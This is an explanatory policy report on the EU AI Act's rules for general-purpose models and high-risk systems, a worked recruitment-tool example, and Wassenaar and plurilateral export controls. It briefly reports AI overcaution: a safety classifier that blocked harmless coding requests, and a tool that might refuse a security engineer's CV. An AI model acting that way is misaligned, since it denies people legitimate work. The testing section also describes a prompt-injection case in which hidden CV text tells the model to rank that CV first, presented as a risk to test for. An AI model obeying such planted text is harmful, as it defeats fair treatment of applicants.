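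It is harder to say whether the Act covers a model used only for internal research. A model that writes training code in California contributes to future products, but the developer could argue that it is not essential to any of them. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the exception for purely internal use does not cover models with systemic risk. However, that exception matters only once a developer has put the model into a system that it sells or puts into service. Under the Act, a company puts a system into service for its own use only if the use is in the EU. A model that American staff run on American servers therefore seems to be outside the Act. If the developer moved the same work to its servers in Ireland, the duties might well apply.

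A company could therefore avoid European supervision of its most sensitive research by doing it outside Europe. The Act would apply to the resulting model if the company later sold it in Europe, but by then the company's internal use of the model might already have caused the harm people feared.

### Research, defence and older models

IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* describes the Act's exclusion for research and prototyping before release, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to notify the Commission before training. The guidelines address this conflict by treating a model's life as starting with its main training run. A developer that plans to sell the model has duties from that point, while an experiment that never leaves the laboratory remains exempt. The guidelines are not binding, and a developer could ask the EU's Court of Justice to read the exclusion more broadly.

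The Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If the American developer sold the same model to a European army and to the public, the public version would still be subject to the Act. A model built only for an intelligence agency would be exempt, however dangerous it was.

Developers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The guidelines extend this deadline to later versions that the same developer builds from the same main training run. A model could therefore become much more capable over two years of improvements and still have the 2027 deadline. The developer in the case has no extra time if it began selling in Germany after 2 August 2025.

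### Models withheld from Europe

A developer can avoid the Act by not supplying its model in the EU. To be safe, its terms must clearly exclude the EU, including use of the model in products that other companies sell there. Otherwise, if a Canadian customer built an app on an American developer's model and sold it in France, the model would count as being on the EU market and the American developer would be its provider.

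If the developer has excluded the EU and the customer sells there anyway, the customer becomes the model's provider. It must then evaluate and secure a model it did not train and may never have had a copy of. Few companies could do that, so the rule mainly deters customers from selling there.

Withholding a model from the EU protects Europeans from some risks of using it, such as manipulation by a chatbot, but it doesn't stop an attacker elsewhere from using the model against a European hospital. The AI Office would have little power over the developer in that case, because its authority depends on access to the European market.

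### Too heavy or too weak?

Most complaints that the duties are too heavy concern the 10^25 threshold. Euronews (2025) reported that the technology lobby group CCIA called it outdated and wanted the EU to raise it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany also wanted a higher figure, to ease the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher known for warning about AI's dangers, also supported revising the threshold.

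Critics are right that the 10^25 threshold no longer identifies the most advanced models, which are the ones systemic risk is supposed to concern. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that in April 2026 tens of further models were about to pass it. Even 758 rented H200s, the limit under the US rule on data centres, could supply that much compute in about 13 months.

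Article 51 requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, which it can do without a new Act. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes the threshold as under review. If it were raised to 10^26, the developer in the invented case would still exceed it by a factor of three, but Article 55 would not apply to many smaller companies.

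A higher threshold would also leave out some models that take relatively little compute to train but are unusually good at something dangerous. The Commission could designate those models individually, but in 2026 it gave low priority to the detailed criteria for doing so, according to an internal document described in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026). It can still use the general criteria in the Act's Annex XIII, but raising the threshold would be safer if the detailed criteria were ready first.

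Other critics doubt that the AI Office can do its job. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy organisation Pour Demain that found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The shortfall is a serious problem because companies write the evidence that the Office reviews. Reviewers have to know enough to notice which tests a company left out, and companies can pay people with that expertise far more than the Commission can.

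The two camps want compatible things here. If the threshold rose, the Office could spend its limited time on perhaps a dozen developers instead of reading reports on models that nobody considers dangerous. But more staff would not give the Office the power to approve models before release. Someone who believes that a single bad release could be catastrophic will find the Act too weak even with 160 excellent supervisors, because the supervisors would still check a developer's decision only after it had taken effect.

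## When the EU AI Act requires conformity assessment

The EU AI Act requires conformity assessment for high-risk AI systems, which are finished tools with a stated purpose. A general-purpose model, such as a frontier model, is covered only when a company builds it into such a system. An American developer can therefore sell its model in Germany without an assessment, but a German firm that turns the model into a recruitment tool may need one.

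### Is the system high-risk?

A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of what people use it for.

The first route has two conditions. The system must be a product covered by one of the EU safety laws in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of such a product, and that law must require third-party assessment of the product. Such products include medical devices, toys and lifts. In July 2026, the European Union narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude software that only adds convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A frontier model that chats with passengers in a lift would probably be exempt, but one that controls whether the doors close would not.

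The second route depends on Annex III, which lists sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The employment area covers filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, so the recruitment tool is on the list.

Some systems on the list are exempt because they pose no significant risk. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists the conditions, such as performing only a narrow procedural task. Software that converts CVs into a common format might qualify. But a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, and EU data protection law defines profiling to include automated predictions of someone's performance at work. A tool that ranks applicants by predicted job performance therefore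 cannot use the exemption. A provider that relies on the exemption must write down its reasons and still register the system.

Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, a hiring tool would keep its classification even if a recruiter made the final decision. A firm also couldn't avoid the rules by splitting the tool into one program that extracts skills and another that scores them, because the Commission would assess the two together. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for publishing them. National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines* attributes the delay partly to member states' difficulty in appointing enforcers.

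### Who counts as the provider?

The German firm is the provider of the recruitment tool, so it is responsible for the assessment. The American developer is only the provider of the model. An employer that uses the tool is a "deployer", which has lighter duties.

Under Article 25, another company can become the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives a high-risk purpose to a system that was not high-risk. For example, an employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants may become the provider of a high-risk system, even though it has written no software.

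The chatbot's original provider must then help the employer comply, unless it has clearly stated that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. If the terms of service include such a ban, the employer could be left with an assessment it has little chance of completing. Buying a tool that somebody has already assessed would be much safer.

The Act also covers providers outside the EU if their system's output is used in the EU. An American company that used AI on servers in Texas to rank job applicants for a Berlin employer would therefore have the same duties.

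### Testing the recruitment tool

The firm must set up a risk management process that covers normal use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. For example, an applicant might hide white text on a CV's white background, instructing the model to rank that CV first. The firm should test for this before release and keep looking for new versions of the trick afterwards.

The provider must also choose its metrics and thresholds before testing, and the Act lets it set the numbers. Suppose the provider of a hiring tool decides that women must be shortlisted at no less than 90% of the rate for equally qualified men. It runs 1,000 applications from each group, and the tool shortlists 400 men and 380 women. The ratio is 95%, so the tool passes that test. The provider still needs to examine other groups and other kinds of error, and a good ratio does not prove that the tool picks competent people.

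Sometimes the firm will need data on applicants' ethnic origin or health to check for bias. The amended Act allows the firm to use such data only in exceptional cases, when other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The firm must restrict access to the data, may not share them with anyone else, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias.

The requirements for training data are harder to meet. Article 10 of the Act requires data sets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors in view of the system's purpose. The firm can check the job applications it uses for fine-tuning and testing, but not the trillions of words the American developer used, which were not chosen to represent German job applicants. Standards or guidelines need to specify, among other things, how much a company must know about the original training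 data of a general-purpose model.

The results go into a technical file, along with a description of the system's design, its limits and the arrangements for human oversight. The firm also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures for matters such as design, testing, data and complaints. Small and medium-sized companies can use a simplified form for the file, and those with no partner or linked companies may also simplify parts of the quality system.

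### What the developer must supply

The recruitment firm and the model's developer must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the firm needs to comply. The Act does not give the firm a right to the model's weights. The European Union is more specific about what the original provider of a complete AI system owes a company that turns it into a high-risk one: adequate documentation, information about known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. The firm should ask the developer for the same things.

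The firm should also ask for some contract terms that the Act does not spell out. The contract should identify the exact version of the model and require the developer to give notice before changing it and to keep the old version available while the firm tests the new one. Without these terms, a change to the model could leave the firm with a complete technical file for a version of the tool that no longer exists.

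Under the July amendment, a supplier that breaches its duty to cooperate faces the same maximum fine as for most other breaches of the Act. For a tool like this one, that duty begins on 2 December 2027. The developer must already explain its model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, so the firm can ask for that information now.

The Act does not require the developer to accept the firm as a customer. The developer can forbid recruitment uses in its terms if it considers them too much trouble, and a small firm has little power to negotiate. The firm could use an open-weight model instead. The duty to cooperate also covers developers of open general-purpose models, although it is hard to see how a developer could sign an agreement with everyone who downloads one.

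### Internal control or a notified body

Under internal control, which Annex VI describes, the provider assesses itself and needs no outside approval. The German firm checks its quality management system, compares the technical file with the Act's requirements, and makes sure its actual development and monitoring match the file.

Under Annex VII, a notified body examines the quality management system and the technical file. It can see the training and test data, ask for more evidence and run its own tests. If every other reasonable method has failed, it can also ask for access to the trained model, including its parameters. A company that rents a model over the internet does not have those parameters, so it would need the developer's cooperation. If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate and then periodically audits the provider.

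The type of system determines the route, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 43* and, for products, in the July amendment.

| System | Who assesses it | When the duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment tools and other Annex III uses except biometrics | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, with harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications fully applied | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
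| Biometrics, with standards missing or only partly applied | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices, toys, lifts and similar products | Whoever assesses the product under its own safety law, with the AI requirements added | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | Whoever assesses it under machinery law, once the Commission has added AI requirements | By 2 August 2028 |

When a biometric system is intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public supervisor acts as the notified body. A system that is both a regulated product and listed in Annex III follows the product's conformity assessment procedure.

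Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. For a product with high-risk AI, a manufacturer can do so only if it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. Until such standards or specifications exist, the manufacturer will need a notified body.

The German firm may therefore do the whole assessment itself. Hiring an outside auditor would be sensible if its own staff have never tested for bias, but the auditor's certificate would have no special status under the Act. The European Commission can extend notified-body assessment to recruitment and the other listed uses without a new Act. Before doing so, it must consider how well internal control works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

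### Declaration, marking and monitoring

Once the tool passes, the firm signs an EU declaration of conformity, in which it takes responsibility for the result. It must keep the declaration for ten years, according to *EU AI Act conformity assessment*. The firm then adds the CE mark, using a digital version if it supplies the tool digitally. If a notified body took part, its number appears beside the mark. The firm must also register the tool in an EU database before selling it.

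After release, the firm has to collect evidence of how the tool performs. It might ask employers each quarter for shortlisting rates by sex, because real applicants differ from test files. If the tool causes a breach of anti-discrimination law, the firm must report it to the national authority as a serious incident.

Other people can also check the result. A public body responsible for equal treatment can obtain the technical file through the national authority. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* notes that people can obtain explanations of individual decisions based on Annex III systems. If a rejected job applicant asks for an explanation, it might reveal a fault that the firm's own tests missed, but only if the employer tells applicants that it used AI.

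### When the model changes

A "substantial modification" triggers a new assessment. This is a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose.

Suppose the developer replaces the model with a new version. The firm repeats its test, and the tool now shortlists 400 men and 340 women. The ratio has fallen from 95% to 85%, which is below the firm's limit, and a drop that large is unlikely to be chance. If the firm had not planned for the replacement, the change is a substantial modification. The firm must correct the problem and complete a new assessment before supplying the changed tool.

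If the ratio had stayed at 95% and the other results had held up, the firm could reasonably have concluded that it did not need a new assessment, but it would have had to run most of the tests to find out. A small update can matter too. After the June order, Anthropic added a classifier that blocked harmless coding requests more often. A similar change could make a recruitment tool refuse the CV of a security engineer who lists the attacks she has studied.

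The firm could reduce this work by describing in the first assessment which updates it expects, which tests each must pass, and what it will do if one fails. The Act expressly exempts planned changes to systems that continue to learn after release. A replacement model does not fit that description well, but the general definition also refers to changes the provider foresaw.

The same planning would help if the US government suspended access to the developer's model. A firm that had assessed its tool with a backup model from the start could switch within hours. Otherwise, it might have no legal right to sell the tool with the backup, even if the backup worked.

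### Late standards and the new dates

The amendment postponed the duties for listed uses by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products by 12 months, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the Commission had proposed linking the start to the availability of standards and other support, but the final law has fixed dates. The duties will begin on those dates even if the standards are still missing, unless legislators postpone them again.

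CEN and its sister organisation CENELEC are writing the standards, which the Commission originally wanted by April 2025. Following a finished standard creates a presumption of compliance only after the standard's reference appears in the EU's Official Journal. In the meantime, guidance such as the *Conformity assessment guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, can help companies.

Without standards, the recruitment firm has more to explain in its technical file. Biometrics companies have a bigger problem because they must then use a notified body. The delay in standards therefore increases demand for notified bodies, which are also behind schedule.

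National authorities designate notified bodies for particular kinds of AI, using a list of codes that the European Union added in July. The codes cover biometric systems, each group of regulated products, and technologies such as generative AI and agents. Recruitment has no code because nobody needs a notified body for it. The Commission lists designated bodies in its NANDO database, which shows whether a body may assess a particular system.

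To avoid a shortage of assessors, the amendment lets bodies that already assess products such as medical devices check the AI requirements too, if authorities have confirmed that they meet certain conditions. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The amendment's introduction says the temporary power lasts 18 months from July 2026, which would end it about six months before the product duties begin. The operative article sets the application deadline but does not clearly end the power, so a manufacturer should ask its notified body what it has applied for.

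The date on which the German firm first sells its tool matters a great deal.

| First sale of the tool | Does the firm need an assessment? |
|---|---|
| Before 2 December 2027 | Only after a significant change to the design from that date onwards |
| Before 2 December 2027, but intended for public authorities | It must comply by 2 August 2030 even without a change |
| On or after 2 December 2027 | Yes, before the sale |

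The exemption for older systems also covers later copies of the same design. A firm that released its tool in November 2027 could keep selling it to new private employers for years. This gives companies a reason to release products early and leave them unchanged, which is a poor incentive if a newer model would be fairer or more secure.

The exemption may not last long for tools that depend on a hosted model. When the model's developer retires the old version, the firm using it has to switch to another, which may well count as a significant change. A competitor that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can keep the design fixed indefinitely.

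The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, says the Act will take full effect in 2028. It will apply to older systems in public authorities two years later.

### Can the Commission assess a system itself?

The amended Act makes the AI Office responsible for third-party conformity assessments of only certain high-risk systems before they go on sale. These include systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, or belongs to the same corporate group as the developer. The AI Office's role excludes AI in regulated products and several uses by public authorities and in critical infrastructure.

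Among the listed uses, only biometrics can require a third-party assessment, so a model developer would need the Commission's assessment mainly if it built a biometric system on its own model. If the American developer sold its own recruitment tool, the AI Office would supervise the tool, but the developer would still assess it internally. The AI Office is also responsible for AI systems within the largest online platforms and search engines.

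The Commission must entrust the testing to notified bodies rather than to the AI Office. These bodies act on the Commission's behalf and charge the provider directly. The providers apply to the Commission instead of choosing their own notified body, as other companies can, and the Commission can withdraw the work from a body that does it badly. This should make it harder for a large developer to look for a lenient assessor. The arrangement does not give the Commission power to approve the underlying model.

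### Foreign assessment bodies

Article 39 of the Act allows assessment bodies from outside the EU to do the work of notified bodies if the EU has an agreement with their country. Each body must also meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. The EU has mutual recognition agreements with several countries, including the United States, but they cover particular sectors, such as telecommunications equipment, and none appears to cover the AI Act.

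Such an agreement would make it easier to find an assessor, but American rules would still not replace European ones. A laboratory in Boston would have to test a biometric system against the EU's requirements. A successful test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would not count as a European certificate, though a provider could include the results in its technical file.

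Under internal control, the German firm needs no international agreement to commission tests from the Boston laboratory and rely on them as evidence, as long as it takes responsibility for the conclusion. Article 39 would also recognise assessors one at a time, whereas jurisdictional certification would assess a whole country's oversight.

### Do product-safety methods suit general models?

A lift manufacturer knows what the lift is for, what load it must carry and how lifts have failed in the past. Each lift of the same design should behave like the one the inspector tested. A general-purpose AI model has no single purpose, small changes in the wording of a prompt can alter its answers, and its developer may update it every few months. Critics of the product-safety approach conclude that a certificate for such a model would be weak evidence of how it behaves the following year.

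The Act requires an assessment of the tool and leaves the model to other rules. The German firm has to show that the tool handles job applications acceptably, which it can test with job applications. It does not have to show that the model is safe for every purpose. The firm must also monitor the tool after sale and reassess it after substantial changes. This approach works well for recruitment, where the main harms come from the use itself.

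It works less well for dangers that come with the model whatever its use. The theft of a model's weights, for example, poses the same risk whether or not the developer's customer sells recruitment software. The Act's risk management rules for high-risk systems cover only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by giving users adequate information. The German firm can block questions about pathogens in its own tool, but it cannot remove that knowledge from the developer's model or protect the original weights. The Act's separate duties for models with systemic risk are meant to address these dangers, but they do not require independent approval.

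Another objection is that discrimination cannot be measured like the strength of a cable. Whether a shortlisting ratio of 85% is unlawful depends on the job, the applicants and the employer's reasons, and engineers on a standards committee have no special authority to decide that. But they can specify how to measure the ratio, how large a sample to use and what to record. A court or an equality body would then have better evidence than the firm's assurance that its tool is fair.

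A more familiar criticism of internal control is that companies assess their own systems. The recruitment firm chose a limit of 90%, but both versions of the tool would have passed if it had chosen 80%. A notified body might have questioned that choice before release. But requiring a notified body's assessment for every recruitment tool in 2027 would probably create a backlog, because the bodies are not ready even for the systems that already need them. A sensible intermediate step would be to set minimum tests for recruitment tools in the standards, so that a firm could not pass just by choosing an easy limit.

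## How the Wassenaar Arrangement lists items and what Russia can block

A national export control achieves little if the buyer can get the same item from another country. The Wassenaar Arrangement reduces this problem by having the main suppliers control the same items. Its 42 members include the United States, Japan, India, Ukraine, Russia and every EU country except Cyprus, according to its *About Us* page.

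China is not a member of the Arrangement. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), it applied in the 2000s, but the application stalled because members worried about its proliferation record, and China then lost interest. Malaysia, where the supplier in the invented case wants to send its H200s, is not a member either. Taiwan is also not a member, but it has adopted similar controls, according to *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS.

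### How an item gets onto a list

The Arrangement has two lists. The Munitions List has 22 main entries for items specially designed for military use, such as tanks and warships. The List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies has nine categories, of which electronics (category 3) and computers (category 4) matter most for AI. The US control list uses the same category numbers, but the United States created entries 3A090 and 4A090 on its own.

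Members revise the lists once a year. A member proposes a change, the Experts Group discusses it in Vienna, and all members decide at the plenary, usually in December. Decisions require consensus, so any one member can block a change.

Governments then have to put the new entry into national law, which takes time. At the December 2021 plenary, members agreed to control software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors, a type used in the most advanced chips. The US rule followed in August 2022, and BIS needed a further rule for the plenary's remaining decisions, according to *export regulations updated to reflect multilateral regime changes* by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Some countries apply new entries faster. Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement* gives the example of Israel, which is not a member but whose law refers to the Wassenaar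 list "as periodically updated", so new entries apply there at once.

CSIS says adding a new technology can take up to three years. If a member proposed an entry for AI models in January 2027, the plenary might not approve it until December 2029, and American exporters might not have to comply until 2030.

Under the founding text in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015), members also report to each other twice a year on the licences they have refused for dual-use exports to non-members. For especially sensitive items, they must report each refusal within 60 days. If another member approves an essentially identical sale within three years, it must tell the others but may still go ahead. For example, if the United States refused a licence to sell a sensitive type of laser to a buyer in Malaysia and Germany approved the same sale a year later, Germany would have to inform the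 United States, which could object but not stop the shipment.

These commitments are political, and the Arrangement has no formal means of enforcing them. Russia and Ukraine said in a footnote to the founding text that they regarded the dual-use list as a "reference list".

### What one member can block

The founding text requires consensus for every decision the members take together, including the admission of new members. It leaves each export decision to the government concerned.

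| Decision | Who decides | Can Russia block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Add, change or remove a list entry | All 42 members | Yes |
| Admit a new member | All 42 members | Yes |
| Expel Russia | No procedure exists, so all 42 members would have to agree | Yes |
| Let the H200s go to Malaysia | The United States | No |
| Control an item that is on neither list | Each state under its own law | No |

The Cold War committee COCOM gave its members more power over one another than the Wassenaar Arrangement does. A member that wanted to sell a restricted item to the Soviet Union often needed the others' unanimous consent, so the United States could veto a French company's sale. COCOM's members could accept this because they agreed on who their adversaries were. Russia, however, was a founding member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which under its founding text "will not be directed against any state or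 group of states".

Changing the Wassenaar lists requires consensus, though a government can depart from them in its own law. The Nuclear Threat Initiative is therefore misleading when it says that, unlike under COCOM, no member can veto a revision of the lists.

Russia can block new controls, but the same requirement prevents it from removing an existing entry without the agreement of the other 41 members. Its veto is therefore most damaging for new technologies, which have no existing entry.

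Montenegro shows how the veto affects membership. It began trying to join about ten years ago and says it meets all the formal conditions. Russia has obstructed the admission of new members, according to a government document cited in The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025), which carries a Radio Free Europe report. The Russian embassy did not respond to the broadcaster's questions. Relations between the two countries have been poor for more than a decade, mainly because Montenegro joined NATO and Russia invaded Ukraine.

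Joining the Arrangement is one of Montenegro's tasks for EU accession, so Russia can also obstruct part of that process. Exclusion affects Montenegro's export controls less, because its law already refers to both Wassenaar lists. As a non-member, however, it is left out of the confidential exchange of information and has no vote on new entries. One member has also blocked Albania's application, but the European Commission has not said which.

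Expelling Russia is unrealistic. CSIS points out that Russia would have to vote for its own removal, and that trying to exclude it could drive away other members.

### What has passed and failed since 2022

Russia has allowed some controls on advanced chip technology. In December 2019, members agreed to control software for making the masks used in extreme-ultraviolet lithography, along with technology for finishing wafers for 5-nanometre chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *export regulations revised to add emerging technologies*. They agreed to control chip-design software in 2021, two months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

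Since then, several major proposals have failed. According to a European Parliament briefing described in WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025), the EU has expanded its own list to include technologies that Russia blocked. The additions include quantum technology, equipment for making and testing semiconductors, and advanced computing circuits, a category that includes AI chips.

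Smaller changes have continued to pass. The Nuclear Threat Initiative summarises the 2022 and 2023 plenaries, and the plenary chair summarises the next two years in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024) and *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025).

| Plenary | New controls | Examples of other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Supersonic flight technology and submarine propulsion | Updates to existing entries |
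| 2023 | High-performance electronic equipment | Clearer entries on optical sensors, rocket propulsion and encryption |
| 2024 | Sub-orbital spacecraft, and technology for making metal powders for 3D printing | Clearer entries on directed-energy weapons and some materials for chipmaking |
| 2025 | None mentioned | Clearer entries on lasers, cameras and parachutes; removal of some temperature sensors and underwater lights |

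Members can therefore still agree on military equipment and some industrial technology, but they have not agreed on the computing technologies that the United States and its allies most want to keep from rivals.

Wassenaar members deliberate in confidence, so outsiders cannot read the rejected proposals or find out whether other governments shared Russia's objections. A government that disliked a proposal could stay silent if it expected Russia to object.

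The next plenary is due in Vienna in December 2026, chaired by South Korea. No outcome appears to be public yet. The chair issued a statement on the meeting's last day in 2024 and 2025, so the results should appear quickly. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* still listed the December 2025 versions as current in late November.

### Does any entry cover AI models?

No Wassenaar entry appears to cover general-purpose AI models or their weights, and none of the additions announced since 2022 concerns them. In November 2024, CSIS described bringing highly advanced AI applications into the Wassenaar framework as work still in progress. The United States acted alone when it added model weights to its own list two months later. In the invented case, the copy of the weights in Ireland is therefore not a Wassenaar item.

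Two older entries can cause confusion. One covers "neural computers", meaning machines whose hardware can change the connections between its components based on earlier data. An ordinary server that runs a neural network as software does not qualify.

The other entry covers digital computers that are fast at calculations with numbers of at least 64 bits. These calculations are common in scientific simulation, but AI models mostly use 8 or 16 bits, so a server can be excellent for AI and still score poorly on this measure. H200s are also fast at 64-bit arithmetic, so anyone exporting a complete H200 server should check this entry too.

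A specialised model is more likely to be on a list. The lists control some software specially designed for listed equipment, so a model built to steer a particular kind of military drone could be covered. The lists also control the technology "required" to make a listed item, even if that technology has other uses, so a chatbot's answer could contain controlled technology, as it can under US law.

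Members have also agreed to require licences for some unlisted dual-use items, mainly those intended for military use in a country under an arms embargo. A developer may therefore need a licence to send a model to some armies even if no entry describes the model.

### Published weights and the public-domain notes

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) begins with a General Technology Note and a General Software Note, which exempt technology and software "in the public domain". The lists do not specify whether model weights count as technology or software, but this makes little difference because the exemption covers both.

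"In the public domain" has a broader meaning under Wassenaar than in copyright law. As with the US exclusion for published items, an item qualifies if nothing restricts its further dissemination, and copyright alone does not count as a restriction. Open weights therefore usually qualify. Global Affairs Canada repeats the Wassenaar wording in its guide to Canadian controls.

The software note also exempts programs that a company sells to the public without restriction, as long as customers can install them without much help. If weights count as software, a developer that sold copies of a closed model to anyone who paid might qualify for this exemption. The technology note has no equivalent, so it would matter here whether weights are classified as software or technology. Neither exemption would obviously apply to the developer in the case, because its customers use the model remotely and install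 nothing.

Even if all 42 members agreed to control the weights of advanced models, open weights would still be exempt unless members also changed the notes. Members have made exceptions before, excluding encryption software from the exemption for ordinary retail sales, but encryption software in the public domain is still exempt.

A Wassenaar entry for weights would therefore not cover the most widely available models. A developer could also escape the controls by publishing its weights, though few companies would give away a valuable model to avoid a licence application.

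### The mistake over intrusion software

In December 2013, members added surveillance and intelligence-gathering tools to the dual-use list, partly to restrict sales of spyware to governments that might use it against journalists and dissidents.

The new controls relied on a definition of "intrusion software". Roughly, this was software designed to evade a computer's monitoring or protection in order to extract or change data, or to make a program run someone else's instructions. Members controlled the tools for creating, operating and delivering intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

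Security researchers objected to the last part. A researcher who finds a flaw often proves it by writing code that exploits it, then explains the code to the company that has to fix the flaw. That explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software. A researcher in Boston might have needed a licence to warn a software company in Berlin about a flaw that criminals were already using. In 2015, Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Japan that rewarded people for finding flaws, citing the legal difficulty of moving the results across borders.

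BIS proposed a rule to implement the controls in May 2015. After strong industry criticism, the US government accepted in March 2016 that members needed to renegotiate the text. In December 2017, members exempted technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. They also narrowed the control on tools that operate intrusion software to those used for "command and control". The United States did not bring its version into force until 2022.

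An entry for AI models that are good at hacking could easily repeat this mistake, because a model that can exploit a flaw can usually help repair it. The June order against Mythos 5 interrupted that kind of defensive work. A better entry would exempt defensive work from the start, but officials would still have to decide who counts as a defender.

Correcting a bad entry might also be harder now than in 2017, because Russia could refuse to agree. Russia accepted clarifications in 2024 and 2025, but it would have more reason to block a correction that helped Western security companies. A national control is easier to undo. The United States, for example, repealed its entry for model weights without asking any other country.

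### Is the Arrangement paralysed?

CSIS calls the Arrangement ineffective because decisions are slow, the plenary meets only once a year and members have no way to remove Russia. The record on chips and quantum computers supports this view. A company cannot tell from the Wassenaar lists whether all 42 members restrict AI chips.

SIPRI accepts that the veto is a serious problem but thinks the Arrangement is still useful. Members have used it to discuss controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and 3D printing that national governments and the EU have since adopted. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* adds that technical discussions and small updates continued in 2025, and that nobody made a significant effort to dismantle the existing system. Many other laws depend on the Arrangement. The EU bases its common control list on those of Wassenaar and similar groups, so abandoning the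 Arrangement would leave European officials without an agreed starting point.

Both assessments can be right, because CSIS is mainly concerned with whether the Arrangement produces new commitments, while SIPRI also values the technical preparation. If officials from Germany and Japan have already agreed how to define a quantum computer, they can write compatible national rules after Russia rejects the joint one. But many of the same governments also meet in the G7 and other groups, and might have reached similar definitions there without the Arrangement.

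Molnár (2026), in *General Debate Statement*, calls the lists "a global standard" and "a public good". He heads the Arrangement's secretariat and has an obvious interest in saying this, but countries outside the Arrangement also use the lists, which supports his claim. Their use of the lists is a good reason to keep the existing entries, but it is much weaker evidence that members could agree on an entry for frontier AI.

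The Arrangement's value as a technical forum also depends on who attends. In March 2025, the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings. American companies design most advanced AI chips, so members would find it much harder to draft a sensible definition of such a chip without American specialists. Russian officials also take part, so Russia learns early from any proposal what other governments hope to restrict.

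SIPRI suggests members review China's application. This could bring a leading AI power into the discussions and might encourage it to align its own controls with internationally agreed ones. But as a member, China would also gain a veto, including over any entry for the chips that the United States is trying to keep from Chinese companies.

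## How states control new technologies without Russia's consent

If Russia blocks a new Wassenaar entry, other governments can still add the item to their national lists and then ease trade in it among themselves. These plurilateral controls do not require Wassenaar's approval because each state acts under its own law.

France began the latest round in February 2024 with controls on quantum computing and advanced semiconductors. The United Kingdom followed in March, Canada in June, Italy in July, and Spain and Australia in August, according to CSIS. The United States joined on 6 September with a rule that also gave its partners a reason to match its control list.

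### The US exception for matching controls

The American rule covers certain quantum computing items, chipmaking equipment, 3D printing equipment and technology for gate-all-around transistors. The new entries are numbered in a "900 series", as Barr (2024) notes in *BIS Adds New Controls on Advanced Technologies*. Exporters need a licence to send these items to any country, including allies, but BIS (2024) provides a licence exception, called Implemented Export Controls (IEC), for countries that have adopted equivalent controls.

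US exports to an ally require a licence until that ally adopts the same control. Suppose laboratories in two allied countries order the same American cooling system for a quantum computer, but only one country controls exports of such systems. The laboratory in that country can receive its order without a licence, while the other has to wait for one, which gives it a reason to ask its government to adopt the same control.

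Countries qualify item by item, so a country that controls cooling systems but not 3D printers would qualify only for the cooling systems. BIS keeps a table of the eligible destinations for each item, and the exception allows trade "to, among, or within" them, according to BIS's *Implemented Export Control (IEC)*. The first laboratory could later sell its cooling system to a buyer in another country listed for that item without going back to BIS.

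BIS can recognise a partner quickly. Japan expanded its controls on 8 September 2024, and nine days later BIS added Japan, Denmark and Finland to the table. The regulation refers to a dated version of the table, so BIS also had to change that date through a short rule, *Updated License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024). The rule took effect on 16 October.

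In late 2024, CSIS counted 24 technologies and 11 eligible countries (Japan, Australia and nine in Europe), though not every country qualified for every technology. In May 2025 the regulation still referred to the table of 17 September 2024, so the count had probably not changed by then. The number of countries that qualify in December 2026 is unclear, and exporters would need to check the current table.

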